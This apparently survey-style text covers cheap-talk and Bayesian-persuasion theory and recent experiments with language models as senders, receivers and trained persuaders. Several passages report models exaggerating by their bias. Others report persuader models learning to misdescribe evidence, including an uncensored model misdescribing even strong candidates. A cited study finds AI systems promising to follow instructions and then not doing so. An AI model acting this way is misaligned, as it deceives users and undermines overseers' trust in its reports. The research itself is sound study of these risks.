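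Suppose first that x is 0, because less able candidates would hate the demanding job. An able candidate can then upset the babbling equilibrium by saying "I am able". If the employer believes this, the able candidate gets 3 instead of 2, while a less able candidate who said it would get 0 instead of 2. So babbling is not neologism-proof, but the equilibrium in which candidates reveal their ability is. A less able candidate might want to say "I could be either" in the hope of an ordinary job, but an able one would lose by saying it, so the employer has no reason to believe it.

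If x is 3, less able candidates want the demanding job just as much. Everyone would then gain from being thought able, so "I am able" is not credible and babbling passes the test.

With x at 1.5, no equilibrium passes. Less able candidates now like the ordinary job best, then the demanding one, then the trainee post. They won't reveal their low ability, because claiming to be able gives them 1.5 and admitting the truth gives them 1. So in equilibrium everyone gets the ordinary job. But "I am able" is credible against this equilibrium, since able candidates would gain from it (3 against 2) and the others would lose (1.5 against 2). Once employers believed it, they would take silence as a sign of low ability and offer silent candidates the trainee post. Less able candidates would then start saying "I am able" too, and employers could no longer learn anything about ability from the sentence.

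The manager's game has the same defect. With a bias of 0.08, his most favourable message leads shareholders to invest 0.673. A manager with a very good project could say instead "the quality is above s", and if they believed him they would invest the midpoint, (1 + s)/2. For the sentence to be credible, a manager whose project is exactly s must be indifferent between the two investments:

s + 0.08 = (0.673 + (1 + s)/2) / 2

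This gives s = 0.676. Managers above that quality would gain from using the sentence and those below would not, so the sentence is credible and the three-interval equilibrium fails. *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibilty*, a survey, reports Farrell's result that no equilibrium of this uniform-quadratic game is neologism-proof. By the same calculation, however, babbling is neologism-proof once the bias reaches one half, because wherever the cutoff s is, some managers below it would also want to use the sentence. The survey considers Farrell's result a serious limitation because economists wanted a criterion that would select the most informative equilibrium. The test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, described earlier, selects that equilibrium.

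Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap‐talk games*, found in the laboratory that people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. Whether senders abandoned an equilibrium depended on whether the neologism against it was credible, and the receivers' behaviour suggested that they understood why. Literal meaning matters to people even where in theory they could ignore it. However, Farrell's test sometimes rules out every equilibrium, and then it can't be used to predict behaviour.

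### When false claims are costly

In Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a lie costs the sender more the further it is from the truth. The cost may come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying.

Suppose the manager claims a quality of ρ(ω) when the true quality is ω, and pays k(ρ(ω) − ω)² for the difference. If his claim reveals the quality, shareholders invest exactly ω, which is b less than he would like. He could copy the claim of a manager whose project is better by a tiny amount dω. Investment would rise by dω, which is worth 2b·dω to him. His claim would rise by ρ′(ω)dω, and this would cost him 2k(ρ(ω) − ω)ρ′(ω)dω. In equilibrium neither effect can outweigh the other, so

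ρ′(ω) = b / (k(ρ(ω) − ω))

A manager with the worst possible project has nothing to gain from inflating his claim, so ρ(0) = 0. Claims then rise faster than quality until they are about b/k too high. Beyond that point ρ has slope 1, so the exaggeration stays constant.

With a bias of 0.08 and k = 1, a manager whose project has a quality of 0.10 claims 0.17, and one whose project has a quality of 0.50 claims 0.58. Shareholders know that managers exaggerate in this way, so they can work out the true quality. If the second manager honestly claimed 0.50, shareholders would conclude that the quality was 0.42, which would hurt him. Lying is therefore a burden he takes on even though it deceives nobody, much as students in Spence's model take on the burden of schooling that teaches them nothing.

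Managers near the top of the scale run out of room to exaggerate because they can't claim more than 1. Those above about 0.89 all claim 1, so shareholders can't tell them apart. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) showed that without an upper limit, an equilibrium can reveal everything, however small the cost of lying.

Both sides do much better than with cheap talk. The shareholders' average squared error falls from 0.0263 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium to about 0.0001, and the manager's average loss falls from 0.0327 to about 0.012, even including his lying costs. At a bias of 0.3, cheap talk conveys no information, but with lying costs, any k above 0.05 allows some communication. As k approaches zero, almost every manager claims to have a perfect project, and as k grows very large, claims approach the truth.

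Analysts at brokerage firms that also underwrite a company's shares tend to recommend those shares too favourably, and clients who know this can discount the recommendation, as the formula describes. In Kartik's model, k is higher for an analyst whose pay and reputation depend more on accurate forecasts.

Lying costs don't fix the meaning of every message. Kartik's model allows many messages with the same literal content, and at the top of the scale these can carry different information, just as arbitrary labels do. *Meaningful Talk* objects more broadly that, even with these costs, an informative equilibrium comes with infinitely many others, because the receiver updates only on who sends which message and never on its literal content.

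Words can also fail to fit the facts. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a language that differs from what the sender knows by a random amount. An authority that punishes lies can only compare a report with this imperfect language. Heavier penalties therefore reduce deliberate bias but lead the sender to pass on more of the language's errors. For example, a doctor who must pick an official diagnosis from a list might choose the standard category over a more accurate description that an auditor could call false.

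### Readers who believe what they read

Credulous receivers have a similar effect to lying costs. Suppose the manager has no lying cost, but with probability q the reader takes his number at face value. Kartik shows that this is equivalent to a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q), except that the cost is lowest when the manager claims ω + b rather than the truth, because a credulous reader who sees that number invests exactly what the manager wants.

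If half of all readers are credulous, k is 1. With a bias of 0.08, the manager then exaggerates by 0.16 over most of the range, so he claims 0.66 for a project of quality 0.50. A sophisticated reader works out the true quality and invests 0.50. A credulous reader invests 0.66, although the manager would prefer 0.58. The manager doesn't claim 0.58 because a sophisticated reader would take it to mean 0.42. The credulous reader therefore loses more than the manager intended.

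The same sentence, "the quality is 0.66", is therefore misleading for one reader and harmless for the other. Sobel keeps these properties apart with three definitions:

- A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and the sender believes that meaning to be false. How the receiver will interpret it doesn't matter.
- A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Formally, the beliefs after the deceptive message are a mixture of the beliefs after the other message and beliefs that rule out the true state.
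- A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to an action that is better for her in the true state.

The manager's claim of 0.66 is a lie to both readers, but only the credulous one forms a false belief. Salespeople's exaggerations, or "puffery", are lies that deceive nobody if customers discount them fully. A used-car seller can also deceive a buyer without lying, by hiding a certificate that would have shown her the exact score.

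Deception is possible even if the receiver makes no mistakes. In the prosecutor's scheme, the judge's beliefs are correct on average. But when an innocent defendant receives a "convict" report, the judge puts the probability of his guilt at 0.5, whereas an "acquit" report would have made her certain of his innocence. By Sobel's definition, the "convict" report is deceptive in that case.

A true message can harm its receiver without being deceptive. In the three-interval equilibrium, a manager with a project of quality 0.35 truthfully says that the quality is between 0.347 and 1, and shareholders invest 0.673. If he had falsely said "between 0.013 and 0.347", they would have invested 0.18, which is much closer to 0.35 and so better for them. Shareholders still prefer this equilibrium to babbling, because the messages help them on average.

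Ordinary usage and the law don't always separate these properties. Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. The speaker's belief mattered most to whether people called the statement a lie. The American Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, calls a practice deceptive only if it also has a material effect on consumers, which Sobel would call damage.

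### Readers who need an interpreter

So far the receiver has known, or thought she knew, how the sender uses words. In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019) consider a receiver who starts with no idea what the messages mean. Someone on the sender's side accurately explains part of the message to her, but the sender's side chooses which part.

In their example, an employee wants to know whether he will be promoted. The general manager tells him that he "has a future in the company". The head of human resources then explains that in the past this phrase has meant a 50 percent chance of promotion. The example would also work if she had explained the general manager's feeble handshake instead of his words.

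The trick is easiest to see in the courtroom. Suppose that every case file has boxes for fingerprints, witnesses and alibi, and the judge doesn't know what a tick in any of them means. The prosecutor ticks all three boxes for a guilty defendant and one, chosen at random, for an innocent defendant. His assistant picks a ticked box and truthfully tells the judge how often it has a tick: always for the guilty, and a third of the time for the innocent. Her posterior is

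0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3) = 0.56

so she convicts. This happens with every file, so she convicts all 100 defendants and is right only 30 times, when she would be right 70 times if she ignored the files. The best ordinary scheme gets the prosecutor only 60 convictions. He doesn't need to commit to anything either, because no other report could get him more than a certain conviction.

The original example has two boxes and works if the prior is at least 1/3, so it would just fail here. With four boxes, a prior of 1/7 is enough if an innocent file has two ticks and the assistant explains those two together. Eliaz and colleagues prove that the prior needed for complete success falls quickly as messages gain components.

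The judge would see through the scheme if she could read the whole file, since innocent defendants have empty boxes. Asking why the assistant chose this box doesn't help her, because he explains each box equally often for guilty and innocent defendants. So the result depends on her having no other source of explanations. That assumption is less plausible for a judge than for a voter who hears a politician's remarks through a friendly newspaper. The result also shows that accurate explanations are not enough to protect a reader if the sender's side selects them.

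### Language models as senders

Language models have learned from human text what words mean, so they don't have to invent a code when they play a cheap-talk game. In the test by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, where honesty conflicted with the models' payoff, the models mostly stated the true number plus their bias.

The researchers logged 39,569 messages from eight models. Four had no explicit reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other four, which the researchers added after registering their plan, were reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Each model played the same 200 random states at each bias: 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.

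The prompt had five versions. A neutral one gave the rules, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accuracy and honesty. The fourth gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium as a hint. The fifth gave a false hint, with two more intervals than any equilibrium allows.

To measure information, the researchers divided the states into 20 equal bins. Their score is 1 if a message always reveals the right bin and 0 if it reveals nothing. Without hints, the averages were:

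| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Score in equilibrium | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16.4 percent of its messages. The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still far more than in equilibrium. When the bias was zero, they stated the exact truth.

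The models responded very differently to the hint. Gemini 3.5 Flash did even better than GPT-5.5, naming a correct equilibrium interval in 84 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the bias. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four models without reasoning almost never did.

With the false hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of messages, which suggests that it calculated the equilibrium and did not follow the hint. No other model did this in more than 2 percent of messages. GPT-5.5 often replied with labels such as "Interval 9" that fitted the false number in the hint. It may be able to calculate the equilibrium, or it may produce a partition of whatever size the prompt suggests.

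The researchers nearly missed the effect of the hint. They had planned to recover each state from a message by taking the first number in it and fitting a straight line. This worked as long as the messages were plain numbers. With the hint, some messages were labels such as "Interval 7", some were ranges such as 0.51 to 0.74, and some were still single numbers. The program extracted 7, 0.51 and so on, and put them all on one scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven-interval partition to six decimals in 80 percent of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and a score of 0.17.

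The corrected program treats each kind of message separately. It reads a range as its midpoint and estimates the meaning of a label from the states in which the model used it. GPT-5.5's score then rose to 0.54, almost exactly the equilibrium value. The percentages above come from a check the researchers added that uses no statistical fitting and only looks for a correct interval in the text. In a separate comparison, a program that used only sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) treated the models' precise reports as near-babble, because embeddings don't preserve the value of a number. So a reader learns little from even a very informative message if he misinterprets it.

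### Honesty, habit or strategy

In Sobel's terms, a model that is told the state is 0.50 and reports 0.58 is lying. The models added their bias even when the prompt said "Accurate and honest communication is important." But their reports hid no information from a reader who knew they did this.

A habit of stating numbers probably explains part of the result. The prompt gave the state as a number with six decimals and asked for one short message with no explanation. A single number is the obvious reply, and it reveals a lot about the state. A model that had to describe a company or a job candidate in words might be much vaguer. But habit doesn't explain why the models added the bias, because repeating the number would have been easier.

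The models did not clearly fail at strategy either, since vagueness would have given them an even lower payoff than exaggeration against the statistical receiver in this experiment. When the hint led models to use intervals, their losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The models also mostly understood the game. The reasoning models gave both players' ideal actions correctly in 41 of 45 test questions, and the others did so in 39 of 60.

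The simplest explanation that fits the numbers is that the models wrote for a receiver who takes reports at face value. Such a receiver chooses ω + b when the model reports ω + b, which gives the model its highest payoff. The prompts without hints never mentioned whether the receiver knew the sender's bias, so this was a reasonable assumption. The researchers could test the explanation by telling the models that the receiver knows the bias and expects exaggeration. If a model then added twice the bias, it would be anticipating the receiver's discount. If it switched to intervals without a hint, it would be playing the equilibrium.

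On this reading, the high scores are less reassuring, because they measure what a receiver can learn after seeing many messages together with the true states. Someone who asks a biased advisor a single question has no such record, so if he believes the answer, his estimate of the state is off by the full bias, in the direction the advisor prefers.

People also reveal more than the theory predicts. They did so in the experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), where receivers relied on the messages more than they should have, but average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. In *Cheap Talk Games* (2016), Hsieh and Wang found similar overcommunication among people in Taiwan.

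Hsieh and Wang sorted their players by how many steps ahead they seemed to think, which economists call level-k reasoning. The reasoning usually starts from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. A sender who thinks one step further adds his bias, a receiver who expects this subtracts it, and a sender who expects that adds more. People differ in how many steps they take, but nearly all the models' reports match the first step. This match doesn't show that the models reason in steps, since they could have picked up the pattern from human text.

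Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which reinforcement-learning agents also tended to reveal less as the bias grew. These agents start without a language and learn what a message does from the payoffs, so their messages have no prior literal meaning. A language model learns what words mean before the game begins, which may be why its messages reveal so much even when the payoffs favour vagueness. Further training on persuasion could weaken this effect, since such training can also teach a model to make false claims.

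### Cheap talk between language models

When language models play both sender and receiver, the receiver can become suspicious. *Verification Required* (2026) ran a tournament between models in these roles, and reran one pairing under different rules about evidence. The less credible the rules made the messages, the more paranoid and pessimistic the receiver became. Good senders were mostly poor receivers, and vice versa. One model relied heavily on omission as a sender, which made receivers more sceptical and harmed its case. These receivers reacted to what a sender left unsaid, unlike the bot in the experiment by Moore and colleagues.

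*Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which studies negotiation in a game of conquest, points to a conflict between a model's training as a helpful assistant and its role as a competitor. This conflict makes models especially sensitive to prompts and to what other players write, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

In other experiments, the messages are about intentions, and there is no hidden fact to reveal. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, cooperation changed more smoothly over time in most settings.

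Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, extended this to four games, with about 19,200 matches. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. The reduction was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story. Messages made play less steady in five combinations, all with a story about friends or teams. Payoffs also rose, because the players settled more often on the action that is better for both.

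Two of the models, Qwen and Granite, strongly influence these averages. Without messages, they switched back and forth in more than 90 percent of rounds, even in the game Harmony, where one action is better whatever the other player does. A rational player doesn't need messages in Harmony, but messages reduced switching there by 43.5 percentage points. They must have helped the models in some way other than by letting two rational players coordinate, perhaps by giving each model a stated plan to stick to.

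The content of the messages seems to have mattered too. Lorè and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from messages about self-interest. When they removed this pattern during the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models switched actions more often.

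## Commitment: binding a speaker to a policy

Without commitment, the prosecutor would recommend conviction for every defendant, and the judge would ignore the recommendation. *Bayesian Persuasion as a Bargaining Game* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits commitment into three parts: choosing a signalling scheme before the game starts, telling the receiver honestly what it is, and then actually drawing messages from it.

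The value of commitment depends heavily on telling the receiver what the policy is. Suppose the prosecutor programs a tamper-proof machine in advance, but the judge never sees the program. Whatever she assumes about it, he does best by programming it to print "convict" every time, and she can work that out. So a secret scheme gets him no more than cheap talk does, even if it binds him completely.

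### Partial commitment

Most real institutions bind a speaker only partially. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin model this in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022). The sender announces a reporting scheme, but with some probability he can replace the official report with one of his own, and the receiver can't tell which kind she is reading.

In the courtroom, let c be the probability that the report is official. The prosecutor writes "convict" whenever he can interfere. If the official investigation says "convict" for every guilty defendant and for a share y of the innocent ones, the judge follows that word only if

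0.3 ≥ 0.7 (1 − c + cy)

At c = 0.8, the best y is 2/7, down from 3/7 with full commitment. The official investigation is now more honest, which exactly offsets the interference, so the prosecutor still gets 60 convictions. This works down to c = 4/7, where the official investigation has to be perfectly honest. Just below 4/7, no scheme gets him any convictions. Lipnowski and colleagues show that such sudden collapses can happen more generally.

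They also show that interference can help the receiver. In the earlier case, 60 in 100 defendants are guilty and four in five judges are lenient. With full commitment, the prosecutor's "strong" and "weak" reports get him 88 convictions, and lenient judges convict everyone, so they are right 60 times in 100. If he can overwrite 40 percent of reports, he will always write "strong case", so strict judges will believe those words only if they are rare in official reports. His best official scheme now calls no innocent defendant a strong case and openly clears 12 of the innocent defendants. He gets 83 convictions, and lenient judges are right 72 times in 100.

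### Substitutes for a promise

Sometimes the receiver can do without a promise because she can count messages. Xiao Lin and Ce Liu, in *Credible Persuasion*, call a scheme credible if the sender can't gain by swapping messages between cases while keeping each message as frequent as before. The prosecutor's scheme passes. If the judge knows that 60 in 100 reports should say "convict", he can move the word from one defendant to another, but he gets 60 convictions either way. Lin and Liu prove that every scheme is credible when, as here, the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. (He is only indifferent, though, so a grudge against one defendant would be enough to tempt him.)

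A car dealer's payoff does depend on the state. Suppose he has one good car, worth 10 to buyers and 8 to him, and one bad car, worth 4 to buyers and 2 to him. If he labels them honestly, he sells both and gains 2 on each. If he swaps the labels, he sells the bad car for 10, keeps the good one, and gains 8. Buyers see one car labelled good and one labelled bad in both cases. Lin and Liu show that in a market of this kind the seller can't credibly disclose anything useful, although a seller who could commit would reveal everything.

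Evidence can replace a promise too. In the courtroom, the prosecutor won only 30 convictions with hard evidence, but he could prove only guilt. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) considers richer states. Suppose the professor who writes reference letters can prove his students' class ranks, and the suitable students are the top 20 percent. For each student in the top 40 percent, he proves only that the student is in that group. Half of them are suitable, so the recruiter hires them all, just as she would if he had committed to a scheme. A more exact letter would not help a student in the top 20 percent, who is hired anyway. The paper shows that with two actions and a rich enough state, the sender always does as well with evidence as with commitment. With more actions, this also requires that the sender get at least as much in every state as he would if the receiver knew the truth.

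Public commitment to one investigation may not be enough if the sender can run others in private and show only the results he likes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies this case. The original prosecutor gains nothing from extra tests, because "acquit" already proves innocence and no later test can undo that. But a prosecutor whose report reads "weak case" might win over the strict judges with one more test. Dai and colleagues show that he can't get his full commitment payoff in any equilibrium if the judges are uncertain enough about how many tests he can run.

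In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested in the laboratory how commitment affects what senders reveal. Senders chose a rule for their messages and then sometimes could revise the message after seeing the state. The researchers varied how often this happened, and whether a message could be false or could only withhold the truth. In theory, commitment should make senders more informative when they can lie and less informative when they can only withhold. On the whole, senders' behaviour changed as predicted in both cases. But some senders seemed not to respond to commitment, and revealed too little when they could lie and too much when they couldn't. The theory therefore overstates how much a binding rule changes real senders' behaviour.

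### Whether a deployed model can commit

A language model is already a rule for choosing messages. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, give a probability to every possible reply to a given text. The company that runs it usually adds written instructions before the conversation starts, which the user often can't see. The replies therefore come from a scheme chosen in advance, but the receiver doesn't know the scheme. The earlier example of the judge who couldn't see the machine's program shows how much is lost without that knowledge.

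*The Compliance Gap* (2026) likens the trained verbal output of AI systems to Bayesian persuasion, which seems too generous because the receiver in Bayesian persuasion knows the signalling scheme. In the paper's evidence, the systems promised to follow instructions about how to do a task and then did not. People had little success detecting this from the text, and model judges did somewhat better, while records of what the systems had done were almost perfectly reliable. A model's description of its own policy is therefore no substitute for checking what it does.

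Publishing the instructions lets users check the wording. A shop could publish that its assistant must "recommend the product that suits the customer best". Customers would still not know how often the assistant recommends something unsuitable, which they need to know to apply Bayes' rule. They also would not know whether the published text is complete. An unpublished line telling the assistant to prefer the shop's own brand in close cases would change the scheme, even though the published text would still be accurate.

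If the weights are open, outsiders can estimate the model's rate of false recommendations by running it on 1,000 cases where they know the right answer. If the true rate is 3/7, their estimate will usually be within about three percentage points. This works only if the shop runs the same weights with the same instructions on similar cases. The test can also miss rare behaviour. If something in one conversation out of 10,000 triggers a different policy, 1,000 random tests will miss it nine times in ten.

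An outside auditor can test a private model together with its hidden instructions, so an audit may cover what open weights leave out, but it describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the auditor confirms that an assistant follows the prosecutor's best scheme exactly, and the user thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a later update made it say "convict" every time. Her belief in guilt after "convict" is then 0.497, so she acquits. Even a slight doubt is enough to change her decision because the scheme leaves her barely willing to convict. If the scheme were perfectly honest, she would still follow it with the chance of such an update as high as 3/7. A company that expects suspicion therefore has a reason to make its model more honest than the textbook solution.

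The timing of the company's instructions also matters. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, study a party who already has private information when choosing how everyone will communicate. The arrangement that was best before the party had this information may no longer be sustainable. A shop is in this position if it edits its assistant's instructions just after learning of a defect in its product.

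Repeated play is a weaker substitute for commitment than it appears. Suppose a new judge hears each case and cares only about that case, and that everybody learns the truth afterwards. The prosecutor can then build a reputation for honesty, because a single false recommendation to convict ends it. Lying about an innocent defendant gains him one conviction now but loses him an average of 0.3 convictions in every later case. He stays honest if he values the next case at least 77 percent as much as the present one.

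That gets him 30 convictions in 100, and he can't get more, however patient he is. To be believed, he must sometimes say "acquit" about an innocent defendant when "convict" would have brought a conviction. He'll do that only if saying "convict" would lose him as much in future trust as the conviction is worth, so the extra convictions gain him nothing overall.

Later judges can't distinguish a false report the prosecutor's scheme allowed from one it did not. They could if he had to toss a coin in front of a clerk who published the result after the trial. Software might be easier to check than the prosecutor. A computer can record the random numbers behind each reply, and an auditor who has the model's weights, the instructions and that record could in principle rerun the conversation.

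Finally, the receiver may also be able to commit. The judge is right 70 times in 100 whether or not she listens to the prosecutor, so ignoring him doesn't make her less accurate. If she can first announce that she will ignore any investigation that ever implicates an innocent defendant, his best response is an honest investigation, which gets him 30 convictions and makes her right every time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the sender in Bayesian persuasion has two separate advantages, knowing the state and making the first offer, and that receivers will bargain if nothing guarantees him the first offer. A single customer can hardly bargain with the maker of a chatbot, but a government or a large company buying AI services might be able to.

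### Prompts as strategies

If a language model writes the message, someone still has to find a good scheme among all possible texts. Li and colleagues do this with Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion, where a strategy is a probability distribution over prompts. They presented it at ICML 2026 with tests on reference letters, police patrols and the board game Diplomacy, in which players exchange messages. Their 2025 version describes the method in detail and uses the courtroom as a third test.

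In their letter problem, a third of students are strong and the recruiter hires at a belief of 0.5, so the professor's best scheme recommends all the strong students and half the weak ones. The search for a strategy goes like this:

1. A model invents a student's record, with grades, projects and internships. Only the professor's model sees it.
2. The professor's model writes a letter in a prescribed style, such as "Tone: Positive". The recruiter's model reads the letter, following a style instruction of its own, and decides whether to hire.
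3. The program tries out the style instructions collected so far against each other, estimates both sides' payoffs, and calculates how often each side should use each instruction.
4. For each side, a language model proposes new instructions that should do better against the other side's current mixture. The program adds them to the collection.
5. It repeats the last two steps until neither side finds anything new.

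No model's weights change during this search. All the roles in the 2025 experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

Li and colleagues represent the professor's commitment by listing the professor's styles and the probability of each in the recruiter's prompt. They turn the obedience constraint into a penalty in the professor's reward. Calculating the penalty exactly would require going through every possible student record, so the program estimates it from the current record and another model's prediction of what the recruiter will do. Because ordinary chat models tend to avoid misleading, a further model grades how well each letter hides the truth, and the professor's model revises the letter in three rounds.

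To compare the results with theory, the researchers had a model score each letter from 0 to 1 and rounded the score to "recommend" or "don't recommend". After ten rounds of search, either side could gain only about 0.1 by switching to its best response. The professor's model always described strong students honestly and learned to misdescribe some of the weak ones. Without the rounding, performance was slightly worse. With a version of Llama that had its safety training removed, the professor's model sometimes misdescribed even strong students, although describing them honestly would not have lowered the professor's payoff.

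In one courtroom example, GPS data placed the defendant, Emily Carter, far from the crime. The prosecutor's model played down the GPS data, stressed a partial fingerprint and a distant witness, and suggested that she could have slipped out of a party. In the original game the prosecutor chooses an investigation, but here he already has the evidence and chooses how to present it.

Li and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. Removing the obedience penalty changed the rate of lying a lot, but removing the commitment text hardly changed it. In theory, without commitment the professor should have recommended everyone. Li and colleagues suggest that reputation took the place of commitment, as it can when one sender meets many receivers.

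A simpler explanation is that, with the commitment text gone, the professor's reward still included the penalty for recommendations that the recruiter shouldn't follow, which restrains him much as a promise would. His prompt also included a statement that, for his long-term benefit, he need not recommend every student. The recruiter may never have learned much from the removed text anyway, because it gives how often the professor writes in a positive tone, and she needs to know how often weak students get positive letters. The experiments show that a search over prompts can find something close to the textbook scheme, but they are poor evidence that announcing a policy in words makes a model receiver believe it.

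The researchers also had the same two models play five rounds with memory of the earlier ones. The search was now over small programs that choose a prompt based on this history. During training, the sender first leaned towards honesty, then found that deception worked to its advantage. The receiver then retaliated, and the sender ended up lying fairly little. The receiver could make a scheme worthless by ignoring it, much as a judge could in the bargaining version of the courtroom.

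### Commitment inside the message

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, object that people in ordinary conversation aren't told the persuader's scheme in advance. In their method, the persuader describes the scheme in the message by saying what types of person he might be, honest or dishonest, and how likely each is. For example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, he lies about it 80 percent of the time.

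In one of their scenarios, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming. It works with probability 0.8. Bob gains 1 if it does and loses 5 if it doesn't, so without advice he expects to lose 0.2 and refuses. Suppose Alice recommends it whenever it will work, and 30 percent of the time when it won't. After a recommendation, Bob's belief that it will work is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.93, and he expects to gain 0.58. In general, if p₀ is the prior probability of success, u₊ the gain and u₋ the loss, he should accept as long as the probability λ of a false recommendation satisfies

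λ ≤ p₀u₊ / ((1 − p₀)|u₋|)

which is 0.8 here.

But if Alice recommends vertical farming to everyone, λ is 1 and Bob should refuse. She would then want him to believe that λ is 0.3. She can say so without penalty and nobody checks, so her account of her own honesty is itself cheap talk. He et al. call this problem an "infinite regress of skepticism". They answer that a speaker who admits she might mislead you sounds more believable than one who claims to be completely honest. That may be true of many listeners, but a habitual liar can make the same admission. The method therefore needs a somewhat credulous listener, like the readers who took the manager's inflated number at face value.

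Their experiments fit this description. They compared a version that shows the calculation, a version that makes the same case in everyday language, and two ordinary ways of persuading. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as persuader, 1,000 scenarios, and receivers who had been taught about Bayesian persuasion, the success rates were:

| Version | Persuader given the probabilities | Persuader has to work them out |
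|---|---|---|
| With calculation | 98% | 89% |
| Everyday language | 85% | 98% |
| Simple appeal | 21% | 62% |
| Strong rhetoric | 38% | 74% |

These receivers' instructions included a worked example in which the receiver does best by following the recommendation, which may have made them more willing to accept. More seriously, the printed prompt for the version with calculation gives the persuader the probabilities and payoffs but no actual state, so the persuader can't make its messages more favourable when the proposal is good. Its announced 30 percent describes a policy it cannot carry out, yet the receivers nearly always accepted.

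He and colleagues also tested whether the mathematics affected persuasion. In 100 scenarios with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on both sides, correct calculations persuaded informed receivers 80 percent of the time, calculations unrelated to the decision 75 percent, and wrong ones 56 percent. So the receivers noticed some errors, but the small gap between correct and unrelated calculations could be due to chance. The researchers attribute more of the effect to an air of authority than to correct Bayesian reasoning.

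### Training a persuader

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, base a benchmark on Bayesian persuasion. They took controversial claims from four collections of human debates and told a sender model to argue for each one. A receiver model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted one or three rounds. The number of test cases is 475 in the main text but 375 in the appendix.

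DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive of seven senders, raising support by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. In three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by 1.04 and GPT-4o by 0.62. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The researchers then trained a much smaller sender, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples. Its reward was the improvement in the receiver's rating, and the receiver didn't learn. They trained it only against Llama 3.1 8B but tested it against two other receivers as well. The table shows the average gains in three rounds, using the training method called PPO:

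| Receiver | DeepSeek-R1 | Small sender, untrained | Small sender, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.27 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

Training helped against all three receivers, so what the small model learned was not specific to one of them. But persuasion still depends heavily on the receiver. The untrained small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. The difference between receivers is even greater with a single message, where DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points from Llama and 1.48 from Mistral.

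Cheng and You find some agreement with theory. Gains were larger when the receiver began with medium to high confidence in the claim, which is roughly where Bayesian persuasion predicts that a small change in belief can change an action. Larger models also varied their messages more from round to round, which the researchers interpret as adaptive disclosure. This measure is loose because a sender can vary its words without revealing anything new.

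The sender in this benchmark is a prosecutor without commitment. It argues for every claim, true or false, and is prompted to design a signal but never to announce a scheme. A rational receiver can therefore learn only from the facts and reasons the sender gives, not from the fact that it argues in favour. In place of commitment, the receiver's prompt includes an assurance that the sender "still uses the information objectively, as long as it is informative". The benchmark may therefore partly measure how far a model trusts a sender that it has been told is objective.

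### From model receivers to people

Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge whether the receiver behaved sensibly in 149 conversations. The participants judged that the receiver had changed its mind in a reasonable direction 77 percent of the time after the first round and 85 percent after the third. They rated the size of the changes at about 5 on a scale of 7. These ratings show that the receiver's reactions look plausible to people, but not that the same messages would have moved those people by the same amount, or at all.

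He and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages in pairs. The researchers preferred the Bayesian versions 63 percent of the time. They liked the everyday version best, whereas language models acting as judges tended to prefer the one with calculations. Some researchers said that the calculations lent a message authority even when they hadn't checked them. Twenty-five specialists are a small and unusual audience, and they too were rating messages rather than making decisions of their own.

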